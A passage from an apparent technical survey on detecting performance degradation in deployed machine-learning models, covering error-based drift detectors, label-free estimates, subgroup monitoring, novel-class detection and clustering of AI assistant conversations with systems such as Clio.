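A larger shift can be harder to detect. With a threshold of 25, the monitor caught none of the shifts with a jump below 0.11, 92% of those near 0.33, and only 4% of those at 0.50, where the forest adapted fastest. (Minato and colleagues use "blind spot" for the range of shifts that the monitor misses, not for a region of inputs.) A threshold of about 22 worked for jumps between 0.20 and 0.40. Below 0.12, no threshold gave reliable detection with an acceptable number of false alarms. The researchers calculated this limit on simulated streams. If it also applies to the lender, the jump from 5% to 15% would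 fall below it.

The result applies to monitors that accumulate evidence from errors. Minato and colleagues confirmed it in experiments with CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and EDDM, a detector based on the distance between errors. They argue that it also holds for two similar detectors, DDM and ECDD, but did not show this separately. The result does not cover ADWIN or KSWIN, which compare windows of results. On simulated financial data, Page-Hinkley detected none of 1,080 shifts when it monitored the adaptive forest, while ADWIN detected 1,063.

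Window-based detectors can miss shifts or raise false alarms. River's ADWIN checks for changes only once every 32 cases by default. With that setting, it missed more than half of the largest shifts because the detectors inside the forest checked after every case. KSWIN caught all the shifts in the financial data but raised eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 cases on streams where the model already made some errors.

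The evidence for missed shifts comes from simulations. The researchers also tried three versions of a bank-fraud dataset, but the error rate hardly changed, so missed shifts could not occur. On a stream of insect-sensor data with one gradual change, the monitor instead raised too many alarms. It raised 86 with the adaptive forest and 7 with a single tree that had no change detector, probably because the forest kept replacing trees unnecessarily and the new ones made more mistakes at first.

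Whether a missed alarm matters depends on what the alarm is for. If the operator only wants to know when to retrain, a model that has already recovered may need no attention. But a bank would still want to know that fraudsters had changed tactics, and customers might need compensation for the errors made before the model recovered.

When Minato and colleagues tested a forest without change detectors, Page-Hinkley caught every shift with a jump of 0.25 or more in their main simulation. But the forest's accuracy was only about 74.5% after the most severe shift, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest. They also suggest letting the monitor control when the model updates, but have not tested this. Another option could be to monitor a frozen copy of the model while the updated version makes the decisions. The copy's errors would show that the data had changed, but would be little help in judging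 how well the updated version was doing.

### What an alarm leaves out

Most of these methods count a wrong prediction at 0.55 confidence the same as one at 0.99. The tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas and by Timans and colleagues accept any bounded loss, so an operator could set the loss to 1 only when a prediction is wrong and its confidence is above the threshold. The test would then monitor the rate of unknown unknowns. None of the experiments above used such a loss.

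The change would help in the earlier example of 40 unfamiliar borrowers. If 160 of the lender's usual 500 monthly errors are confident ones, the new group raises that number to about 189. This increase of about 29 is a little over twice the typical chance variation of about 13, whereas the increase in all errors, from 500 to 528, was only 1.3 times the typical variation. One month would still not be conclusive, and the lender would need labels for nearly all of its confident predictions. With fewer labels, tests would take longer to detect the same increase.

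Even then, the alarm would not identify the borrowers. Suppose the number of errors rises from 500 to 700 in 10,000 applications. The error rate might have risen to 7% in every group. Or the model might be as accurate as before on 9,750 applications and wrong on about 85% of the other 250. If those 250 are scattered through the month, a detector that uses only the sequence of right and wrong predictions cannot tell the two situations apart.

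## Monitoring before labels arrive

A lender that waits up to two years for a final label wants earlier signs of trouble. Until the label arrives, the lender has only the inputs and the model's outputs as evidence. Monitors for this period track quantities that tend to rise with the error rate, such as how far the inputs have shifted, how uncertain the model is, how much other plausible models disagree with it, or how many errors a second model predicts.

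### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, names two popular ways to compare inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the value at which the share of new cases below it differs most from the share of old ones. The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature into bands and adds up

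PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

If the share of applicants under 25 in a lender's stream rises from 10% to 20%, the PSI for two age bands is about 0.08. The PSI is the same whether the model predicts young applicants well or badly, which is the main problem with this kind of monitor. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) tested both measures on eight datasets, using a rolling window of fifty cases. Both measures easily detected the change in inputs, but they gave too many false positives to show when the model's performance had fallen.

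According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), practitioners use such measures even though they correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance. The measures are attractive because they need no labels and can show which features have shifted. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, says that for this reason they provide more granular detection than error-based monitors.

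### Estimating the error from confidence

If a model's confidence scores are accurate, their average is its expected accuracy. For example, if a month's scores average 0.93, the expected error rate is 7%. Neural networks are often overconfident, so most methods first use old labelled data to correct the scores. One variant uses the gap between average confidence on old and new data to estimate how far accuracy has fallen. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) calls this difference of confidence.

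Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). It picks a threshold t on validation data so that

share of validation cases scoring below t = error rate on the validation data,

and then takes the share of new cases below t as the new error rate. Suppose a lender's model gets 5% of validation cases wrong and 5% of the scores are below 0.62. If 8% of next month's scores are below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 8%. The cases below the threshold don't have to be the wrong ones, as long as the totals match. Across a range of image and text datasets, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

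A single correction for all classes can go wrong when one class is rare. Models tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, and adjusting both by the same amount can widen the gap between them. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address this in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* with MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence. It can therefore estimate sensitivity (for a fraud model, the share of frauds it catches) as well as accuracy. In 6,572 test settings across six tasks, MOVAL beat existing methods in several areas, with 43% less estimation error on real-world classification tasks. The tests mostly covered changes in how images were acquired, such as a different scanner, which alter the picture but not the correct answer.

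### Disagreement among plausible models

If several models fit the old data equally well but give different answers on new cases, the old data did not settle those cases. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor on this idea called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). It works in three stages:

1. **Train.** A neural network turns each input into features. Its last layer then produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The deployed model's prediction comes from the average over that range.
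2. **Calibrate.** D3M draws a random batch of m old cases that were not in the training data. It samples 5,000 alternative sets of labels for the batch from the plausible scores, computes the share of cases on which each set differs from the model's predictions, and keeps the largest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives a reference collection of maximum disagreement rates.
3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for a batch of m live inputs and raises an alarm if it falls within the top α of the reference collection.

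In symbols, the maximum disagreement rate of a batch is

φ = max_k (1/m) Σ_i [1 if ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i, otherwise 0],

where ȳ_i is the model's prediction for case i and ŷ_i^(k) is its label in the k-th sampled set. The maximum is usually much higher than the average. If a batch has 50 cases and each sampled label has a 5% chance of differing from the prediction, a typical set differs on two or three cases, but the most extreme of 5,000 sets differs on about ten, or 20%. If that chance rises to 15%, the maximum rises to about 36%.

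The last stage is a quantile test, so α is also the false-alarm rate for each batch when nothing has changed. Nguyen and colleagues set it to 10% in their benchmark tests. An operator testing one batch a day at that level would get about three false alarms a month.

The table gives the share of batches in which D3M raised an alarm after a shift known to harm the model. The figures are averages over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

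| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 89% ± 20 | 93% ± 5 | 99% ± 2 | 100% ± 0 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% ± 10 | 45% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 | 99% ± 1 |
| UCI Heart Disease | 38% ± 19 | 25% ± 28 | 69% ± 33 | 99% ± 1 |

Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. The model learned to detect cancer on images from three hospitals and was tested on images from another, which used different staining and equipment. With ten images, D3M did far better than methods that compare inputs, the best of which detected the shift 42% of the time. Detectron, an older disagreement method, detected it 97% of the time, but it has to train a new model for every batch, whereas D3M only runs the existing one.

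The heart-disease results are much noisier. With 20 cases, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so one run of the calibration could produce a useful monitor and the next an almost useless one. Two of the study's choices also make D3M look better in the table. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which the false-alarm rate on old data was below 10%, and repeated the process until they had ten such runs. An operator could apply the same check before deployment. But the researchers also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shift, which an operator cannot do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

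The researchers also tested D3M on a model that predicted death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. They trained the model on older records and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In another test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and every method detected the change. This is not surprising, since 7.8% of the oldest group died within 14 days, compared with 0.8% of the youngest. The test on later records is better evidence for D3M because it avoided unnecessary alarms that other methods raised.

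D3M's theoretical guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. Under these guarantees, a shift counts as harmful if some plausible model disagrees with the deployed one more often than before, which can happen while the deployed model is still right. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if plausible models can disagree with the deployed model just as much on old data as on new data, D3M is hardly more likely to raise an alarm after a harmful shift than when nothing has changed. They suggest training a more accurate model, which leaves less room for disagreement on old data.

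### Predicting the model's errors

A second model can also learn, from past cases, where the first one tends to go wrong. *MPP* (2019) described an early version, the Model Performance Predictor, for tracking deployed models. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, combined the idea with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts. They use the second model, the error estimator, only to rank cases from low to high error, because its predicted errors are often too far off to stand in for the true ones.

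They train it on half of a labelled calibration set. On the other half, they search for two cut-offs: one on the true error, which defines a high-error case, and one on the predicted error, above which the monitor flags a case. They choose the pair that catches the largest share of high-error cases while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. On live data, the monitor tracks the share of cases that it flags, and raises an alarm when

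(share of live cases flagged) − (share of calibration cases flagged wrongly) − margins > (share of calibration cases flagged correctly) + margin + tolerance.

If the monitor flagged 10 of every 100 calibration cases, 8 correctly and 2 wrongly, it raises an alarm when the share of live cases it flags has clearly risen above 10%. The margins allow for chance and, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, let the operator check after every case.

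The estimators predicted the size of errors poorly. Their R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was consistently below 0.3 on four datasets covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. The estimators still flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases (the "power" of the flag), both before and after the data shifted. False flags after a shift were almost always below 25% of the total, though they sometimes reached 40%.

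When the researchers simulated thousands of shifts on these datasets, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The version that simply substitutes predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Natural shifts were harder to detect. Using US census data from 2014, the researchers trained a model for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Simple substitution detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

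The monitor's control of false alarms assumes that the share of live cases it flags despite their low error, averaged over time so far, never exceeds the same share in the calibration data. A benign shift can break this assumption by bringing in applicants who look risky but repay. When Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption against the true labels, it held in only about half of the shifts. In the others, the excess was often less than one percentage point. But the margin for live data shrinks as cases accumulate, so even a small excess, if it lasts, can eventually set off a false alarm unless the tolerance absorbs it.

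Amoukou and colleagues also compared their monitor with Detectron, which looks for a classifier that agrees with the deployed model on old data but disagrees with it on new data. Detectron raised false alarms in 1,126 of 1,700 tests on batches of 100 health records with no shift. With the largest batches, it detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their monitor detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

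### When only the correct answers change

None of these monitors can detect a pure concept shift, in which the inputs keep their distribution and only the correct answers change. The proof is short:

1. The deployed model is frozen, so its label f(X) and confidence s(X) are fixed functions of the input X. So are the outputs of any other frozen model, including an error estimator.
2. Whether the monitor has raised an alarm after n cases therefore depends only on X₁, …, X_n, plus any random sampling that the monitor does itself.
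3. X₁, …, X_n have the same joint distribution with or without the concept shift, so the probability of an alarm is the same too.

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore raise an alarm during a pure concept shift 5% of the time, no more often than when nothing has changed. Solozobov created such a shift by altering loan outcomes, and the readings of four monitors stayed the same. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, note that many methods said to detect concept drift watch only the inputs, on the assumption that inputs and answers change together. They often do, as in a recession. Inputs can also include past outcomes, such as missed payments on earlier loans. A rise in defaults will then show up in later applications, but those past outcomes are in effect labels that arrived late.

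Even when the inputs do change, they may not reveal whether the error has risen or fallen. Consider a model that sorts suspicious payments, half of which are fraudulent. New accounts make 80% of the frauds and 10% of the genuine payments, and the model labels every payment from a new account as fraud. It is wrong 15% of the time. Then the share of payments from new accounts rises from 45% to 66%. There are at least two possible explanations:

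- New accounts have become more common, but a payment from a new account is as likely to be fraudulent as before. The error rate falls to 13.5%.
- Fraud has risen to 80% of suspicious payments, but new accounts still make 80% of the frauds and 10% of the genuine payments. The error rate rises to 18%.

A model's inputs and outputs can be identical in two cases where its accuracy differs. Garg and colleagues prove that old labelled data and new inputs are enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data only if an assumption about the shift uniquely determines P(Y | X), the distribution of correct labels given the inputs. Every label-free estimate of accuracy therefore relies on such an assumption, whether or not its designers state it.

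### How the monitors handle confident errors

Suppose again that 40 of a lender's 10,000 monthly applications start coming from a new kind of borrower. The model is wrong about 30 of them, and its confidence is 0.97 for all 40.

Average confidence predicts 1.2 errors among these borrowers, compared with 2 among the 40 ordinary applicants they replace. Its estimate for the month therefore falls from 500 errors to 499, while the true number rises to 528. ATC counts all 40 predictions as correct because their scores are above its threshold, and its estimate falls to 498. Recalibrating the scores on old data does not help, because old data only show how often a score of 0.97 was wrong in the past.

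D3M has the same weakness, because its disagreement rate is closely tied to confidence. The model's confidence is the average of the plausible scores for the label it predicts, and D3M samples its alternative labels from those same scores. The chance that a sampled label differs from the prediction is therefore

P(ŷ ≠ ȳ) = 1 − s(x).

For a borrower with a score of 0.97, a sampled label has a 3% chance of disagreeing with the model's prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong. D3M samples each case separately, so its maximum disagreement rate depends only on the confidence scores in the batch and on chance. This holds exactly at the setting that Nguyen and colleagues used for the heart-disease, CIFAR-10.1 and hospital data. For Camelyon17, they flattened the scores before sampling, which makes disagreement more common, but the rate still depends on the same scores.

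Methods that train separate models can do better. In the example of black dogs and white cats, one model might rely on colour and another on nose shape. Both would label every training picture correctly, but they would disagree about a white dog, even if both were confident. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all plausible models make. If a forged payslip produces the same inputs as a real one, every model that fits the old data will approve the applicant.

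An error estimator can flag likely errors even when the model is confident. If the calibration data contain white dogs that the model confidently called cats, the estimator can learn to flag white dogs, and the monitor can then detect a rise in their number. Amoukou and colleagues tested this kind of case on photos of faces. The model did badly on men with blond hair, and the researchers made such photos more common in the stream, but the estimator's training data came from the same collection and so could include them.

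The estimator can miss an entirely new kind of error. If the forgers look like salaried applicants with no missed payments, and the model was nearly always right about such applicants in the past, the estimator will rank the forgers among the safest cases.

Comparing inputs can reveal a new kind of case whatever the model's confidence, if some feature sets the case apart and there are enough examples. Suppose the 40 borrowers all work in an industry whose share of applications rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The PSI for that feature is about 0.006, compared with 0.08 for the harmless increase in young applicants. A threshold low enough to catch the new borrowers would also trigger alarms for many harmless changes.

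### The case for an imperfect warning

Supporters of label-free monitoring accept that it has blind spots. Solozobov argues that fraud and credit operators need it because their labels arrive after long delays, and that it can be reliable within limits its users know about. The census results partly support this. The error estimator's alarms came on average about 430 cases after the shift began. A lender with 10,000 applications a month receives that many in a day or two, but has to wait at least three months for its first default. Few of the alarms in that test were false, so most would have been worth investigating.

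The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. The same monitor missed more than half of the harmful shifts, and it could not detect a pure concept shift or a new group that looks like a safe one. A lender can reasonably order extra checks after an alarm, but it shouldn't cancel routine checks because there hasn't been one. Even a small number of true labels would help, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses them to correct the bias in a model's predictions for unlabelled cases.

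## Locating the failure in subgroups and new kinds of input

A model can start failing badly on one kind of case while its overall error rate barely moves. To find such a failure, an operator can divide the stream into subgroups and track the error rate in each, which requires true labels. The operator can also look for inputs unlike anything in the training data, which requires no labels, but the model may handle those inputs well.

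### How a small subgroup disappears in the average

If a subgroup makes up a share s of the stream and its error rate rises by d, while the rest of the stream stays the same, the overall error rate rises by only

s × d.

A lender's model might normally be wrong about 5% of applicants, whatever their background. If the error rate jumps to 15% in a subgroup that makes up 2% of applications, the overall rate rises by 0.02 × 0.10, from 5% to 5.2%.

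This dilution makes the failure slow to detect, because the number of cases required grows with the inverse square of the rise. For the overall error rate, that number is proportional to 1/(s × d)². Inside the subgroup it is proportional to 1/d², but only a share s of the stream belongs to the subgroup, so collecting those cases means waiting for 1/(s × d²) cases in total. Watching the subgroup directly therefore reduces the wait by a factor of

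[1 / (s × d)²] ÷ [1 / (s × d²)] = 1 / s,

which is 50 for a 2% subgroup.

If an alarm requires the extra errors to reach three times the typical chance variation in the error count, the lender needs about 107,000 applications to detect the overall rise, which takes almost 11 months at 10,000 applications a month. For the subgroup, the same formula gives 43 applicants, or about 2,100 applications in total. But the formula is less accurate for small samples, and an exact calculation gives about 70 applicants, or 3,500 applications, which arrive in ten or eleven days.

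The lender doesn't know which subgroup will fail, so it has to watch many, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If it watches 200,000 subgroups and divides the permitted false-alarm probability equally among them, it needs about 240 applicants from the failing subgroup instead of 70. Getting that many takes 12,000 applications, a ninth of the number needed to detect the failure from the overall error rate. The number of applicants needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so watching more subgroups requires only modestly more applicants.

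*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) tests how dilution affects four common detectors. Its Subgroup Agrawal benchmark generates artificial loan applications with attributes such as salary, age and education, and one of ten rules determines the correct decision. In half of the experiments, a random subgroup gradually switches to a different rule. The researchers ran 100 experiments for each subgroup size, from 1% of the data to all of it, each with a small decision tree and a stream of 200,000 cases.

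The detectors were DDM (which tracks the error rate), EDDM (which tracks the distance between errors), and HDDM and FHDDM (which both use a limit on how far an average can stray by chance). All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more. Below that size, they missed many changes but raised no more false alarms. As the subgroups grew, DDM improved earliest and EDDM latest.

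These results may overstate how well the detectors work, because the researchers tuned each one on the benchmark. But some of the missed changes may have been harmless, since two different rules can give the same answers within a small subgroup.

Dilution may not explain all the misses either. In one of the researchers' examples, accuracy falls to zero in a subgroup making up 2% of cases, which lowers overall accuracy by about two percentage points. Chance typically changes average accuracy by no more than about 0.3 points between the first 50,000 and last 50,000 cases of such a stream. Comparing those two periods would easily reveal the drop, even if a detector designed for quicker changes missed it.

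### Watching thousands of subgroups at once

DriftInspector, which Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024) introduced in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, first finds every subgroup that makes up at least a minimum share of the training data, then monitors each one. A subgroup is a combination of attribute values, such as "woman, under 36, private-sector job". With a minimum of 1%, a census dataset of 48,842 people yielded 192,099 subgroups, many of them overlapping.

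Checking each person against each subgroup separately would be slow, so DriftInspector uses matrix multiplication. Matrix P has a row for each person and a column for each attribute value, with a 1 wherever the person has that value. Matrix G has a row for each subgroup and divides a total weight of 1 equally among the subgroup's conditions. Membership is then

M = ⌊P × Gᵀ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A man of 30 with a private-sector job meets two of the three conditions in the example, so he scores 2/3, which rounds down to 0. A woman who meets all three scores 1. Multiplying M by the lists of right and wrong predictions gives the counts for every subgroup at once. This was at least 100 times as fast as running any of the other detectors on each subgroup separately.

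DriftInspector compares a reference window with the current one. If the model got a predictions right and b wrong in a subgroup, the estimated accuracy μ and the variance ν of that estimate are

μ = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

ν = (a + 1)(b + 1) / [(a + b + 2)² (a + b + 3)].

The test statistic is

t = |μ_reference − μ_current| / √(ν_reference + ν_current),

and DriftInspector raises an alarm if t is above 5 for any subgroup. In the census experiment, each window held about 4,070 people, so a 2% subgroup had about 81. A rise from 4 errors to 20 in that subgroup gives a t of only 3.6, even though the error rate is five times as high. It takes 29 errors, an error rate of 36%, to pass the threshold. A lower threshold would detect smaller rises but would produce more false alarms across so many subgroups.

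Giobergia and de Alfaro tested the method on the census data and on CelebA, a collection of about 206,000 photos of faces. They picked a subgroup at random, then changed the correct labels of its members in the census data or blurred the photos in CelebA. The table shows the share of these changes that each detector missed, averaged over subgroup sizes:

| Detector | Census data | Face photos |
|---|---|---|
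| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.8% |
| DDM | 25.3% | 12.1% |
| Page-Hinkley | 26.0% | 1.5% |
| ADWIN | 45.4% | 24.3% |

DriftInspector raised false alarms in 1.6% of the unchanged census streams and none of the unchanged photo streams. Page-Hinkley missed slightly fewer changes in the photo streams but raised false alarms in 57% of the unchanged ones. DriftInspector was less reliable on noisy readings from a simulated digital display, where the researchers changed the whole stream instead of one subgroup. It raised false alarms in 45% of the unchanged streams and missed 56% of the changes. The other detectors were also close to guessing.

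The method also ranks subgroups by t, which helps locate the failure. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, its top ten subgroups scored 0.71 for the census data and 0.98 for the photos, compared with 0.15 and 0.31 for a random order. In one experiment, the researchers blurred photos of young people with big lips, lipstick and wavy hair. That subgroup ranked 17th out of 26,597, and many of those above it were narrower versions of it, with "heavy makeup" or "oval face" added. An engineer would quickly find the right area but would have to recognise that the top results all describe one problem.

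These experiments measured ordinary accuracy, but an operator could use the method to monitor the rate of unknown unknowns in each subgroup instead.

DriftInspector's main weakness for this purpose is that it chooses its subgroups during training, so it can miss a combination that was absent from the training data but becomes common later in the stream. Giobergia and de Alfaro argue that monitoring a combination with no cases is pointless, and give the example of men between 100 and 120 inches tall.

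In the earlier lending example, 40 of the 10,000 monthly applicants are new borrowers, and the model gets 30 of them wrong. They make up 0.4% of the stream, below the 1% minimum, but DriftInspector can still detect them if they all fall into one broader subgroup. If that subgroup normally has 100 applicants and five errors a month, it now has 140 applicants and 35 errors. Comparing one month with another gives a t of 4.5, and comparing two months with two others gives 6.5, so the alarm would come once the lender had labels for the second month. But none of the monitored subgroups would isolate the new borrowers if they were scattered over many subgroups, or if all they had in common was an industry code that did not exist when the lender trained the model.

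### Detecting new classes

Novel-class detectors need neither a list of subgroups nor new labels. They look for groups of inputs that lie far from the known classes. Komorniczak and *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) outline how one popular method, MINAS, does this:

1. Before deployment, MINAS divides the training cases of each known class into small clusters.
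2. If a new case falls inside one of these clusters, it gets that cluster's class. Otherwise, MINAS puts it in a short-term memory.
3. When the memory is full, MINAS clusters the cases in it and keeps only the groups that are large and compact enough.
4. If the centre of such a group lies far enough from the known clusters, MINAS declares a novel class. If it lies close to one, MINAS treats the group as an extension of that class.

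Waiting for a group to form prevents a single odd case from being treated as a class, but it delays detection. Suppose that fake-merchant fraud, the novel class in the earlier example, starts to make up 0.4% of a bank's suspicious payments, and another 1% are familiar kinds that fall outside every cluster. A memory of 1,000 cases then takes about 71,000 suspicious payments to fill, and about 286 of the stored cases come from fake merchants. A memory of 100 fills after about 7,100 payments but holds about 29 fake-merchant cases, which are harder to distinguish from a chance clump.

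Komorniczak's 2026 method can mark a single case as novel without waiting for a group. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input and then tries to reconstruct it. Reconstruction usually works worse on unfamiliar inputs. The method learns which reconstruction errors are typical in the first batch of data, then marks a later case as novel if its error would have been very unusual in that batch. It also saves memory by storing one number per case instead of all the case's features.

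Komorniczak compared this method with MINAS and with ECSMiner, an older method that also clusters cases in a short-term memory. The comparison included a simple baseline that marks a case as novel when a classifier's confidence is below 0.9. These are the average results for artificial streams with five novel classes:

| Method | Novel cases caught, little separation | Known cases accepted, little separation | Novel cases caught, wide separation | Known cases accepted, wide separation |
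|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 47% | 73% | 99.6% | 69% |
| MINAS | 6% | 97% | 80% | 97% |
| Autoencoder | 42% | 81% | 92% | 84% |
| Confidence below 0.9 | 47% | 70% | 58% | 97% |

"Separation" is the distance between the classes. The last row measures unknown unknowns almost directly. Even when the classes were far apart, the classifier gave 42% of the novel cases a confidence of at least 0.9, and all of those predictions were wrong. ECSMiner, MINAS and the autoencoder caught many more novel cases than the baseline in these streams. When the classes were close together, none of the four methods in the table caught half of the novel cases. A fifth method, not in the table, caught 73% but accepted only 45% of the known cases.

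The autoencoder method had the best average rank when Komorniczak gave equal weight to catching novel cases and accepting known ones. But the novel classes made up 20% of the data, and a new kind of error may be much rarer. Suppose only 40 of 10,000 cases are novel and the rates for wide separation still apply. The autoencoder would catch about 37 of them but also flag about 1,560 ordinary cases, while MINAS would catch 32 and flag about 300 ordinary ones. An operator who checks each flagged case by hand would probably prefer MINAS. Komorniczak also tuned all the methods for these streams beforehand, which is difficult when nobody knows what the novel classes will look like.

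All the clustering methods need a limit on how far a case can lie from a cluster before it counts as unfamiliar. A common limit is three standard deviations, but this fails when there are many features. With d features, an ordinary case lies about √d standard deviations from its cluster's centre, so when d is well above nine, nearly every ordinary case falls outside the limit. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) instead uses the distance within which 99% of ordinary cases should fall, which is about 4.1 standard deviations for 6 features and 9.7 for 64. The monitor then tracks the share of recent cases that fall outside every cluster.

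On satellite data with 36 features, this change raised the AUC for distinguishing contaminated and clean windows of data from 0.50 (chance) to 1.00. The method also did better than its competitors when unfamiliar cases were sparse. When they made up 2% of each window, its average AUC across seven datasets was 0.86, compared with at most 0.73 for eight detectors that compare the data without modeling the clusters.

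Anyone monitoring a stream must also decide whether the detector should keep updating its model of normal data. Parrino and colleagues compared 19 anomaly detectors that stay fixed after training with 10 that update themselves, using time series from 17 real-world datasets. The fixed detectors did better in most streaming settings. Their lead was smaller on series whose distribution had changed, but the self-updating detectors did not overtake them. Parrino and colleagues think that modelling the patterns in time series well matters more than updating.

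A detector that updates on every case may also come to treat a new kind of fraud as normal before anyone has looked at it. Komorniczak's design avoids this with two autoencoders. One adapts whenever the data change. The other identifies novel cases and learns a new class only after someone has confirmed it.

### Extracting new cases from a deployment sample

*Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples* (Abrahao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses an ordinary classifier to find new kinds of input. The method takes a random sample of unlabelled deployment cases, gives them all the same dummy label, "class m + 1", and adds them to training data with m known classes. It then cross-validates, splitting the combined data into parts and predicting the labels of each part with a model trained on the others. It discards the sampled cases predicted to be in a known class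 and keeps those predicted to be in the dummy class. Finally, it trains a new classifier on the original data plus the kept cases, so that the classifier can label an input "unknown".

This works because correctly labeled examples outnumber the familiar cases with the dummy label. Suppose there are 10,000 training photos of cats and dogs, and a deployment sample of 900 cats and dogs and 100 rabbits. For every cat or dog with the dummy label, there are about 11 similar animals with a correct one, so the model usually classifies it as "cat" or "dog". The rabbits resemble only one another, so most stay in the dummy class. A much larger sample would weaken this effect, and a much smaller one might contain hardly any rabbits. Sampling rates between 6% and 10% worked best in the researchers' tests.

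In one test, the training data contained only five of the ten handwritten digits. A score that combines accuracy on known and unknown digits rose from 69.5% to 97.2%, while the best existing method reached 92.9%. In tests with photos, the method recognised between 95.2% and 99.9% of the images from unfamiliar collections. It usually also made the classifier slightly more accurate on images from familiar collections.

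A live stream would be harder. The unknown digits made up about half of the test data, far more than the 0.4% in the lender example. The deployment sample also came from the test data, so it already contained the kinds of input the new classifier would have to recognise. On a stream, an operator would have to take a new sample and repeat the training whenever another kind of input might have appeared.

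Abrahao and colleagues also assume that unknown unknowns form clusters separate from the known classes. Under that definition, a white dog could count as an unknown unknown even if the original model would have labelled it correctly. A familiar kind of input can cause the same problem if it becomes much more common. If the sample is one-tenth the size of the training data, a kind of input that is more than ten times as common as before would outnumber its counterparts in the training data and tend to stay in the dummy class. The method extracts these cases without an oracle, but someone still has to find out which of them the original model got wrong.

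### Clustering live traffic

People can ask an AI assistant for almost anything, so there is no short list of known classes to compare new cases with. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system Anthropic uses to group conversations with its AI assistant, Claude, without a preset list of topics. A Claude model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted help with. Clio turns the summaries into lists of numbers, groups similar ones, and has a model write a title and description for each group. It then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad topic such as "writing assistance" and work down to narrower ones.

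The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It placed 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so an operator could afford to do it often.

Tamkin and colleagues use "unknown unknowns" for uses and risks that nobody anticipated, not for confident errors. For example, their tool Clio found a large group of conversations from many different accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the group as a whole revealed a network of automated spam accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after its October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer.

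Clio also helped locate errors in Anthropic's classifiers that flag harmful conversations. The researchers asked Claude to rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed revealed specific mistakes. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation, and they wrongly flagged combat statistics for the game Dungeons & Dragons. This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

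Clio is not suited to rare problems. Tamkin and colleagues note that it may group unusual conversations badly, would not identify a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. To protect privacy, Clio ordinarily discards clusters with too few users or conversations, so its results could omit a small blind spot. Anthropic drops this rule for safety investigations and lets only a few authorised staff see the results.

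Later systems protect privacy more strongly, which makes the conflict between privacy and finding rare topics more explicit. *Urania* (2025) adapts Clio's approach to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one conversation hardly changes the results. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) uses keywords instead of clusters of numbers. A language model lists keywords for each conversation, and Calliope adds random noise to the keyword counts and removes rare keywords. A language model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords and assigns the conversations to them.

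Calliope generally did better than Urania, especially when the privacy settings were strict. But under the strictest settings there may be no keywords left, in which case the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The resulting list may look sensible, but nothing new in the traffic can influence it.

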